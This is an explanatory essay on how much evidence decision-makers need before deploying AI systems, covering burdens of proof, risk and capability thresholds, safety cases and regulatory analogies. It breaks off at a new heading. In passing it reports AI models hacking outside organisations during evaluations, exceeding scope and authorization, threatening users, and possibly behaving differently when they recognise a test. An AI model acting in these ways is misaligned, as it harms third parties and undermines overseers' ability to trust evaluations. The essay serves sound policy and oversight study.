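# Standards of evidence for deploying AI systems, and review by non-expert decision-makers

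## What is decided when an AI system is approved, and who decides?

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release, and someone then has to judge whether the results are good enough. That judgement is a deployment decision, the choice to release an AI system, release it in limited form, delay it or withhold it. Deployment includes use inside the developer's own company, which usually comes first. The decision can be wrong either by putting an unsafe system into use (a false approval) or by holding back a safe one (a false refusal). Company directors, ministers, officials and buyers make these decisions, and most of them could not repeat the tests themselves.

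A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system. Its weights are the numbers that training produced, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Much of the later discussion about reversing a decision depends on who holds the weights.

### The options, and which of them a developer can undo

Internal use is the least visible option. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Staff then use the model for ordinary work, such as writing code, or for research on the next model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the models that their makers appear to have used internally before releasing them. A company can switch such a model off quickly, but undoing the model's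 work is harder because the code it wrote is in the company's products and its research has shaped the next model. The company also faces little outside pressure to look closely. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts the public scrutiny that follows a release with the absence of any external accountability for internal use.

In a limited release, the developer gives access only to chosen outsiders. Google released Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, this way on 30 September 2026 and kept it from the general public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In a general release, anyone who signs up or pays can use the system. In both cases the weights normally stay on servers that the developer controls, and users reach the model over the internet.

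Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out a finer scale of six levels of access, from systems that nobody outside the developer can access, through staged, hosted and cloud access, to models that people can download and finally to systems whose training data and code are also open. The step that matters by far the most for reversing a decision is the one at which copies of the weights leave the developer's control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such releases as irreversible. People can copy, modify and share the weights, and malicious users can remove the safeguards. Weights can also leak before a developer chooses to release them. Solaiman reports that Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 and planned to release the weights afterwards, but they leaked 12 days later.

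A developer that has not released a model's weights can still withdraw the model after deployment. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small group of customers, because the developer can then update or shut down every copy with minimal disruption. A company can also withdraw a model after general release, but this disrupts everyone who has come to rely on it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, and Anthropic responded by disabling Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. The government lifted its curbs less than three weeks later. Withdrawing a model does not take back information that users have already obtained from it, such as a dangerous recipe.

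Delay and refusal are the easiest choices to reverse, since the company can release the model later, but both have drawbacks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (the most capable ones) and pushed back the full internal deployment of one, and that he spoke of "costly delays". People outside the company lose out too. If the model was safe all along, a security team that could have used it to find flaws in its own software will never get those months back.

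Refusing one kind of deployment also leaves the others open. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. A company can therefore refuse to release a model to the public but let its staff use it, so anyone who hears that a model has been withheld still needs to find out from whom.

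### Who decides, and what they cannot check

Inside a company, senior executives make the decision, and the board of directors or one of its committees oversees the most serious cases. Government officials have recently begun to share in the decision. In June 2026, OpenAI limited its model GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners because the US government asked it to. The Department of Commerce approved a broad launch in July after further government testing, according to Dawn's *OpenAI to unveil GPT-5.6 on Thursday after delaying launch*, which cites a source quoted by the news site Axios. If that account is right, someone at the department was deciding whether the public could use the model, even though the framework is voluntary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

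Buyers make a narrower decision. A hospital considering a diagnostic tool, or a city council considering a chatbot to answer questions about benefits, decides whether to use the system for its own patients or claimants, and has no say over whether the system exists. Some buyers demand a formal argument for safety before they pay. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the UK Ministry of Defence requires one for all the equipment it acquires.

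All these people may be non-expert decision-makers, meaning people with authority over deployment who could not personally check or reproduce the technical evidence. Even intelligent people with technical training can be non-experts in this sense, because it depends on the evidence under review. For example, an engineer who has spent ten years building language models and now sits on a board may read that a new model cannot help a beginner make a biological weapon. To check this, she would need enough microbiology to tell a workable answer from a merely plausible one, practice in the separate skill of drawing out a model's best performance, and probably access to a version of the model without its safeguards. She may have none of these, though she could be the board's best judge of a different evaluation, such as one of the model's programming ability.

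Solaiman argues that developers know their systems best, but that understanding a system's effects takes a mix of disciplines that one organisation rarely has. Buhl and colleagues observe that regulators learn about models later than developers do, and that some of what developers know is tacit and hard to pass on, even where the law requires them to share information.

### Burden, standard and threshold

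Four terms recur in arguments about deployment, and people often run them together.

The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence and who loses if it is inconclusive. Drug companies bear this burden, so a company that submits inconclusive trial results to the regulator does not get a licence.

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before the decision-maker accepts a claim. In court, for example, a claimant in a civil case usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, whereas a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Evidence that is strong enough to win a civil case can therefore be too weak to convict someone of a crime.

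A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that the decision-maker will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards or stop. For example, a company might decide that once a model can guide a beginner through making a toxin, nobody outside the company may use it until better safeguards are in place.

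The standard of proof and the risk threshold are the easiest pair to confuse, because both can be expressed as probabilities. Suppose a developer claims that its model has less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a disaster. The risk threshold is the one-in-a-million figure, which is part of the claim. The standard of proof is how sure the board must be that the claim is true. The board's confidence is how sure it actually is, which may be very low even when the claimed risk is tiny.

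Capability thresholds are useful even though risk is what matters, because capability is easier to measure. Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as more principled but think estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that capability thresholds are the most common approach in companies' safety frameworks, the policies that set out how developers will manage severe risks.

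Substituting capability for risk leaves out how many people want to cause harm, what resources they have and how well society has prepared. A model has the same capabilities whether only twenty vetted laboratories can use it or anyone can download its weights, but the risks are very different. Koessler and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 2023 framework used "risk thresholds" for limits that it defined by what a model could do. A director who hears that a model is "below the risk threshold" should therefore find out whether the speaker means a limit on risk or on capability.

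### What lands on the decision-maker's desk

The evidence comes mostly from model evaluations, which test what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do despite its safeguards. In capability tests, evaluators give the model tasks in fields such as chemistry or computer intrusion and record how far it gets.

Safeguard tests examine the protections around a model. A red team, a group whose job is to attack the system, tries to get forbidden help from it. The team's failure is evidence in the model's favour only if the team was competent. In *Safety cases at AISI*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that trusting any failed search for problems requires a separate argument that the search was reliable, for example that the red team was capable and had a strong incentive to succeed.

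Tests of conduct measure what a model tends to do when nobody is trying to misuse it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 on the basis of such tests. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. She gave no simple pass mark, and described a trade-off between a model that oversteps its instructions and one that gives up when a task gets difficult. One weakness of these tests is that a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

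Incident records show what has already gone wrong, and they can exist before a system is released. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had hacked three outside organisations, which staff had discovered by reviewing 141,000 past evaluation runs. After an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google reported in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* describes both cases. They suggest some caution about a clean record, since it may only mean that nobody has checked the logs yet.

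Finally, there are outside opinions from government testers, hired red teams or academic specialists. These are part of external review, in which people outside the developer examine its evidence and argument. Outsiders have less reason to want the system approved, but they also tend to have less time with the model, and they see only what the developer chooses or is obliged to show them.

### System cards and safety cases

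When developers release an AI system, they commonly report their evaluations and safeguards in a document called a system card, which can run to hundreds of pages. A director who reads all of it will learn a lot about test scores but may still not understand why those scores mean the product is safe.

A safety case is meant to supply that missing step. Buhl and colleagues define it as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting and use. The developer writes it, and someone else reviews it before it goes to the decision-maker. The burden of proof is on the developer, because the system is assumed to be unsafe unless the argument is convincing. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power, petrochemicals and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules was enough.

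A safety case has four parts, and Buhl and colleagues illustrate them with an imaginary model.

The objectives define "safe enough." For example, an objective could require the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths to be below one in ten million. The top-level claim is that the system meets these objectives.

The arguments connect that claim to things people can test. Here the developer argues inability, meaning that the model could not cause harm on this scale even if it tried, because it stays below a number of capability limits and those limits are in the right place. A safety case therefore requires more than a table of scores does, since the developer must justify the limits as well as show that the model stays under them.

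The evidence for the individual steps includes evaluation reports, the results of expert consultations on where the limits should lie, a report from external red-teamers, and a forecast of how much the model could improve after release.

The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds. The hypothetical model is open to anyone with a free online account, and an AI monitor flags suspected misuse to staff. The case allows for one year of expected improvement in the tools and prompting methods that people build around the model, after which the developer must write a new case. Scope matters particularly to buyers because a developer may exclude a use such as medical diagnosis, and a hospital that wants the system for diagnosis then cannot rely on the developer's safety case.

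The two documents are less distinct in practice. Buhl and colleagues remark that system cards arguably already contain implicit inability arguments. Spelling these arguments out makes it easier for readers to raise defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a step in the argument if true, such as "the red team had only two days".

Critics say that safety cases create false assurance because an adequate one is so hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. The practice is new in AI, and Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports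 that OpenAI was still calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" in September 2026.

### The board and Model M

The board of a fictitious company must decide whether to release a system called Model M. Management proposes a general release, with the weights kept on the company's servers. Evaluators tried 300 times to get the model to provide help that could contribute to a serious attack, and never succeeded.

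The board knows the number of attempts and the result, but none of its directors could repeat the tests. It also knows that it could withdraw the model later, but could not take back what users had learned from it by then.

The board does not know how skilled the evaluators were, how long they had, or whether they tried 300 different approaches or repeated a handful many times. It cannot tell whether Model M lacks the dangerous knowledge or has it and withheld it, or whether the model recognised that it was being tested. It has no estimate of how many people would try the same thing after release, how persistent they would be, or how much damage a single success could do. The directors have also not yet agreed how much risk they would accept, or how sure they would want to be that the true risk is below that limit.

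## Should the developer prove safety, or should others prove danger?

When a board cannot tell whether a model is safe, the burden of proof determines whether the model is released. The board deciding on Model M knows that evaluators failed 300 times to get dangerous help from it, but cannot tell how much those failures prove. Suppose the directors are still unsure after discussing it. They will withhold the model if management has to show that it is safe, but release it on the same evidence if objectors have to show that it is dangerous.

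People can switch the burden of proof without noticing. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger in very cold weather. NASA managers disputed their data, and Thiokol's management withdrew the advice. The shuttle broke apart the next day, killing its crew of seven. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, told the presidential commission that Thiokol had always had to show that its rockets were ready to fly. On the evening before the launch, they had instead tried to prove that the rockets would fail, and could not. He realised only days later that the question had changed. Challenger's nine earlier successful flights also made the warnings easier to dismiss, as *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out.

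A rule can require developers to produce evidence without making them lose if that evidence is inconclusive. For example, a law could require developers to test their models and publish the results, but let them release the models whatever the results were. Many proposals that sound as if they make developers prove safety only require them to produce evidence.

### The case for putting the burden on developers

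Developers hold most of the information about their systems. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, which sometimes threatened its users. Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. An outsider who had to prove that a similar system was dangerous would need evidence that the company had but preferred not to share. Companies also have a reason not to create that evidence. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide that warns firms about engineers who report possible design faults by email, because an opposing lawyer may later show the email to a jury.

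Developers also gain from release, while most of the harm would fall on other people. If a company may release a model unless outside testers find a problem, it does best when those testers are few, hurried and have limited access. If the company has to make the case that the model is safe, weak testing counts against it, so it has a reason to pay for better tests.

When a harm cannot be undone, waiting for proof of danger may mean waiting for the harm itself. *Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal for licensing advanced AI, traces American drug law's requirement for evidence of safety to a disaster in 1937. That year the company S.E. Massengill tested a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and shipped 633 crates of it. The medicine contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died before inspectors had recovered the last of it.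 A 1938 law then obliged companies to submit evidence of safety. Once a developer publishes an AI model's weights, inspectors cannot collect the copies as they collected the medicine.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, wants a similar rule for AI. In an interview with the Guardian, which Libnanews dates to 3 November 2026, he called for an authority modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Companies would have to give it "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm before releasing it, according to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*. Hinton compared releasing products and suing afterwards to the way thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects, was handled. He is not asking for a halt. In an October interview, he said AI would not stop and that its value in science, medicine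 and education was too great to refuse, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026).

The thalidomide comparison is better than it first appears, because the United States already had the 1938 law when the drug's makers applied to sell it there. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, rejected the application because she found the evidence of the drug's safety inadequate. She did not have to prove that it caused birth defects. Most of the harm occurred abroad, and *Certified Safe* puts the number of affected births in the US at 17.

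*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) contains the most detailed version of the proposal for AI. A regulator would first list the kinds of catastrophe it wanted to prevent and set a risk threshold for each. The developer would then have to show that its activities keep each risk below the threshold. The paper's illustrative thresholds are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for loss of control over AI systems, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The paper does not specify what period these cover, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year would allow about ten times as much risk over a decade as the same limit for a model's whole lifetime.

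Wasil and colleagues would accept several kinds of evidence. Developers could show how a model behaves across many varied inputs, including hostile ones. They could also show that they understand its internal workings, for instance by identifying which of several models that behave identically in a test had been trained to disobey when unobserved. Evidence about the training process and the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans would also count. Wasil and colleagues admit that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced anything that would meaningfully strengthen a developer's case for safety.

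Hinton and Wasil's group would both put the burden of proof on the developer, but they would ask it to prove different things. Hinton's test weighs benefits against harms, as drug regulators do, so a riskier model could pass if it were useful enough. This is easier to defend for drugs, where the patient who takes the risk is usually the one who hopes to benefit. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon endangers people who may never have used it. That is a reason to limit the risk regardless of the benefits.

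### Objections, and how far the replies succeed

Critics object that nobody can prove an AI system poses no danger. A developer can show that competent people searched for dangerous behaviour and found none, but they could always have missed some. A law that required such proof would therefore be, in effect, a ban.

Supporters reply that regulators of other dangerous technologies do not demand certainty. Wasil and colleagues cite the American rule that the designer of a nuclear reactor must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. But reactor designers have methods for estimating how often parts fail, and AI developers have nothing comparable. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) judged that methods for assessing the risk of general-purpose AI were too new to provide good quantitative analysis. A regulator that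 insisted on the 1 in 100,000 figure would therefore either ban the most advanced models or invite developers to invent numbers. This objection defeats the demand for that figure, but a regulator could still place the burden on developers by setting a standard they could meet, such as a safety case for a narrow use that survives hostile review.

Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, who say that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI "is not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. If they are right, developers cannot show that this risk is low and critics cannot show that it is high, so the decision about whether to release a model will always go against whichever side has the burden of proof.

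The best-known objection to the precautionary principle is that delay can also harm people. The milder form of the principle, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The stronger form, which a group of scientists and activists set out in the Wingspread Statement of 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form gives no guidance because every option carries risks. Approving a drug may kill people, and so may refusing it, so a principle that forbids anything that might cause serious harm forbids both. Sunstein thought the principle only seems to give an answer because people notice some risks, typically new and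 vivid ones, and overlook others.

Drug regulation provides examples of what he had in mind. In December 2020, as the epidemic worsened in both countries, Britain authorised the Pfizer covid vaccine nine days before the United States did. Officials have reason to err towards refusal, because people can name the victims of a bad drug but can rarely name anyone who would have lived if a good one had arrived sooner.

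Sunstein's criticism is decisive against a principle that covers only the harms of acting. But a burden of proof can apply only to some kinds of harm, and the decision-maker can consider the harm of delay when deciding how much evidence to demand. Sunstein accepted special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that regulators also considered the drawbacks of those precautions. A developer can also reduce the harm of delay by releasing a model to the people who most need it while the case for wider release is incomplete. When Anthropic judged in 2026 that its model Mythos was too good at hacking for general release, it gave access to companies including JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft so that they could repair weaknesses in important software. Organisations outside such a programme still have to wait, which is a disadvantage for a small hospital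 with old computers.

Another worry is that a company that voluntarily spends six months gathering evidence of safety may lose customers to a less careful competitor, which would then have more money and influence over what happens next. The usual answer is to impose the burden of proof by law, so that every company selling in the country faces the same delay. This covers domestic competitors and foreign ones that want to sell there, but it does little about a foreign developer that uses its model at home, or a domestic one that keeps a powerful model for its own staff. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, including use inside the company, as the first of five obstacles to its own licensing scheme. If the law applies only when a model is sold, it could even encourage companies to keep their strongest models in-house.

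Dean Ball, who helped to draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objected to giving any single body the power to refuse a licence. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* (April 2026), he argued that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too broad for one agency to handle. He also expected the AI industry and its opponents to put political pressure on the agency, and he considered licensing "too deep a concentration of power" over a technology that so many people will use.

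The argument about scope is a strong objection to a licence that certifies a model as safe in general. As Libnanews observes, a drug has a limited set of uses, whereas people use one AI model for very different tasks and developers can connect it to new tools after release. An approval would therefore need a stated scope, as a safety case does. But an agency could review only a few severe dangers. Ball takes a similar approach when he proposes that developers be open about cyber-attacks, biological weapons and AI systems that act on their own for long periods.

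Pressure on the agency is harder to answer, because a company that needs a licence has a strong incentive to win over the officials who grant it. Ball instead proposes a network of private organisations that would check developers' claims about their safeguards. These organisations would need funding and access to the developers' systems, and Ball does not say who would pay. If developers paid and could choose their inspectors, they would choose lenient ones. His plan also divides the burden of proof. Developers would have to disclose evidence and let others verify it, but no official would hold back a model because the evidence was inconclusive.

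### Must governments prove danger before they regulate?

Governments must separately decide how much evidence they need before making a new rule. They may demand strong evidence of danger before making any rule, even one that would require developers to produce evidence. When California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he insisted that regulation be based on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

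There is a serious argument for requiring others to prove danger. Restrictions are costly and hard to repeal, the list of imaginable harms is endless, and money spent on a speculative danger can't be used to fight frauds that are happening now. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, says governments should first understand the marginal risk, the risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. If a search engine already provides the same dangerous instructions, withholding a model that repeats them does not make anyone safer.

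Casper and colleagues quote both Newsom and Casado and reply that too high a standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. They describe how tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". This history is a reason to be suspicious when an interested party asks for more evidence, but the request may still be right, since some alarms about new technologies have been false.

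Casper and colleagues more usefully distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for example by forbidding a particular release. Process rules require developers to follow certain procedures, such as registering large models, assessing risks, reporting incidents or commissioning an outside assessment. Ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, which might forbid something harmless, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, which can reduce the ignorance. They propose 15 process measures and argue that leading developers have already promised to take even the most burdensome. They call the downside of registration "practically negligible", but don't estimate what the whole package would cost a smaller company.

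Both camps want policy to generate evidence, so they are closer than their slogans suggest. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues that Casper's group criticises, calls for a high standard of evidence where a policy is "highly committal", but also for testing, incident reporting and a registry of models. One practical obstacle is that researchers who measure how easily a model can be misused often have to break its safeguards. This typically violates the developer's terms of service, and the researchers risk being banned or sued. A government could give them legal protection without first settling whether the model is dangerous.

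### How other industries divide the burden

Laws on other products show that the burden can fall in many places, sometimes on different parties for the same product.

| Product | Who must show what | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs, US | The company must show that the drug is safe and effective | FDA | Before sale |
| AI medical devices cleared by similarity, US | The manufacturer must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale | FDA | Before sale |
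| Driverless cars, US | The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal safety standards. The regulator must show a safety defect to force a recall | No federal approval, but some states, including California, require a permit | Certification before sale, recall after |
| New chemicals, US | The manufacturer must give notice, and the regulator must reach a finding on risk | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Before manufacture |
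| Existing chemicals, US | The regulator must show an unreasonable risk | EPA makes the finding, which companies can challenge in court | After sale |
| Chemicals, EU | Companies that make or import a tonne or more a year must register safety data. Authorities must show an unacceptable risk to restrict a substance | European Chemicals Agency, with the European Commission deciding on restrictions | Registration before sale, restriction usually after |

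A time limit can shift the burden of proof to the regulator. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Since the reforms of 1962, companies have needed the agency's explicit approval. American law on new chemicals changed in the same way in 2016. Before that, a manufacturer could go ahead if the EPA had not acted within 90 days. An AI law that required developers to submit evidence but let them proceed if the regulator did not respond within a month would in practice put the burden on the regulator, and an understaffed agency would lose many cases by missing the deadline.

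When the regulator has to prove danger, even a substance known to be harmful can be hard to ban. The EPA worked for ten years on asbestos, which was known to cause cancer, before banning most uses of it in 1989. A federal appeals court struck down most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that less burdensome measures would be inadequate. Congress later removed that requirement, but the agency must still show that an existing chemical poses an unreasonable risk.

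Most AI medical devices on the American market were cleared on the basis of their similarity to earlier devices. This route is quick, and reasonable if a new device closely resembles one with a good record. But small differences can add up. The tenth device in a chain may closely resemble the ninth but have little in common with the first, and the first may never have undergone a clinical trial. An AI developer could similarly argue that each model is only slightly more capable than its predecessor. Each step would look harmless, and nobody would have to justify the total increase in capability.

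### A burden that shifts, grows or comes later

One compromise lets developers release models until a warning sign appears, then makes them prove that continuing is safe. California did something like this with driverless cars. It had allowed Cruise to operate cars without human drivers in San Francisco. In October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her along the road. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. To get the permits back, Cruise would have had to convince the state that it had dealt with the problems.

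This design lets harmless products through quickly and does not require anyone to predict every danger. It relies heavily on someone noticing the warning sign and reporting it, but the developer is usually the first to see the sign and has the most to lose. The design therefore needs the process rules that Casper and colleagues recommend, particularly incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The parties also have to agree on the warning signs beforehand. After the Challenger disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote, in a passage that Wasil and colleagues quote, that damage to seals on earlier flights had been a warning that something was wrong. Managers had seen the damage but took it as reassurance because the shuttles had come back safely. The design suits harms that start small, because the burden shifts too late if the first sign of trouble could be a catastrophe.

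The burden of proof could also grow with the danger. EU chemicals law requires more data as the amount of a chemical that a company makes or imports each year rises past 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. *Certified Safe* proposes licensing only those AI models whose training will use more than some very large amount of computing power. A developer would need permission before training such a model, and would have to submit details of the model, its expected abilities and its security measures. During training, the developer and the regulator would draw up a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. The developer could deploy the model only after the model passes these tests, and only under stated conditions. The scheme borrows from the certification of new aircraft types in the United States.

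Computing power is easy to measure in advance but only loosely related to danger. A small model that specialises in biology might be more dangerous than a large one that mainly writes advertisements. *Certified Safe* acknowledges this problem. It also acknowledges that nobody yet has a list of requirements that would guarantee a model is fit for release, which is probably a harder problem. Casper and colleagues sensibly point out that a limit on computing power has to be more accurate if crossing it bars the developer from releasing the model than if it only requires registration, because a mistake then has much more serious consequences than some paperwork.

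Liability can also place a burden on the developer after release. Under this approach, the developer needs nobody's permission to release a system, but anyone it harms can sue. No official has to understand the technology in advance, and the company, which knows most about the risks, has a financial reason to reduce them. In an ordinary lawsuit, however, the injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, which puts the burden back on an outsider. Courts and legislatures can ease that burden. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to software and other products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, lets a court presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Casper and colleagues suggest letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its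 competitors, so that a company gains nothing by keeping poor records.

Liability works best when the harm can be traced and the company can afford the damages. A hospital whose diagnostic system misses a tumour can identify the product, the patient and the loss. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, investigators might never connect the two, and the damages could exceed everything the developer owned. The developer can't lose more than that, so the threat of a lawsuit would be a weak reason to hold the model back.

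## How sure must a decision-maker be before saying yes?

If developers bear the burden of proof, they lose when the evidence is inconclusive, but this rule doesn't determine how strong the evidence must be. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers a way to set that standard by comparing the harm of wrongly approving a system with the harm of wrongly rejecting one.

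### A rule that follows the stakes

This analysis assumes a board can only release a system or withhold it. Releasing a safe system brings a benefit, B, and releasing an unsafe one causes a net loss, L. Withholding a system brings neither, so a false refusal, which withholds a safe system, means people miss the benefit B.

Let p be the probability that the system is safe, given everything the board knows. On average, release gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × L, so it is worthwhile only if

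p × B > (1 − p) × L

which rearranges to

p > L / (L + B).

Only the ratio of L to B matters, so the board does not need to put either in pounds or lives.

| Loss if the system is unsafe | Release only if the probability of safety exceeds | Largest acceptable chance that it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| L = B | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| L = 9B | 0.9 | 1 in 10 |
| L = 99B | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| L = 9,999B | 0.9999 | 1 in 10,000 |

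Suppose the directors considering Model M agree that a safe release would do an amount of good B, and that an unsafe one would do 99 times as much harm. They then need to be more than 99% sure that the model is safe before releasing it. If they are 95% sure, release would gain 0.95B and lose 4.95B on average, a net loss of 4B. If they are 99.5% sure, it would bring an average net gain of 0.5B. If testers have tried 300 times to get dangerous help from the model and failed, how far that should move the directors towards 99% depends on the quality of the tests.

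The directors also have to agree on what "unsafe" means, because L depends on it. A car with bad brakes is unsafe even if it never crashes. Suppose the loss from a disaster would be a million times B, and an unsafe model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one. The average loss from releasing an unsafe model is then about 1,000B, so the board needs to be about 99.9% sure that the model is safe. If the directors used the full loss from the disaster as L, they would demand 99.9999%, because they would be assuming that an unsafe model is certain to cause a disaster.

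### Courts and their standards of proof

The civil standard of proof, the balance of probabilities, corresponds to a probability threshold of 0.5. It suits disputes in which wrongly deciding for either side is about equally bad. For example, wrongly making a defendant pay £10,000 does roughly as much harm as wrongly denying a claimant the same sum.

The criminal standard reflects unequal stakes. William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only when it is more than 10/11, or 91%, sure. American courts also have an intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence, which they apply when a state wants to confine someone to a psychiatric hospital. Courts rarely put a number on this standard,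 but commentators who do often choose about 75%, which implies that wrongly confining someone is three times as bad as wrongly leaving them free. By the same reasoning, the board of Model M needs to be surer than a criminal jury.

The ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions depends on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries can tell the guilty from the innocent, as well as on the standard of proof, so a 91% threshold does not guarantee a ratio of ten to one. If every defendant were guilty, no standard could produce a wrongful conviction. Similarly, under a 99% threshold, the share of approved models that are unsafe can differ from one in a hundred. It will be smaller if most models are well above the threshold, and larger if boards are overconfident.

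Philosophers of law disagree about whether these standards are probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes an imaginary murder case against a woman called Alice. The evidence includes a DNA match, a witness who saw her run away, a report of earlier threats and a friend who gives her an alibi. Probabilists would combine all this into a probability of guilt and compare it with a threshold. Ross's *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* discusses a well-known difficulty for this view, the proof paradox. In a version by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, 1,000 people attend a rodeo but only 499 have paid, and the organisers sue a spectator chosen at random. The probability that he did not pay is 50.1%, which is enough for a civil claim. Yet the evidence has nothing to do with him in particular, and hardly anyone thinks he should lose.

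On a rival view, courts decide which side's explanation is more plausible. *Decision theory, relative plausibility and the criminal standard of proof* argues that the two views are compatible because they cover different aspects of the same decision.

The paradox has a counterpart in AI. A developer might argue that none of the last 200 models caused a catastrophe, so the next one is very probably safe. Part of the legal objection is that it is unfair to punish a person for what others did, but nobody owes a model that kind of fairness, and insurers routinely rely on statistics about groups. The developer's argument is weak because the new model can probably do things that the previous 200 could not. A board should therefore insist on evidence about the model it is considering.

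*Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2011) criticises the traditional legal standards for ignoring how people respond to them. It argues that, if the aim is to maximise social welfare, the right standard depends on how many harmful acts the threat of liability deters and how many harmless ones it discourages. These numbers have almost nothing to do with whether a claim is more likely than not. Kaplow compares setting the standard to deciding when to treat a patient, where a doctor should weigh the benefit to people who have the disease against the harm to those who only appear to have it. A strict standard for AI might similarly lead developers to build safer models, or to abandon useful ones. The formula L/(L + B) leaves out both effects because it treats the model as fixed.

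### What drug trials suggest

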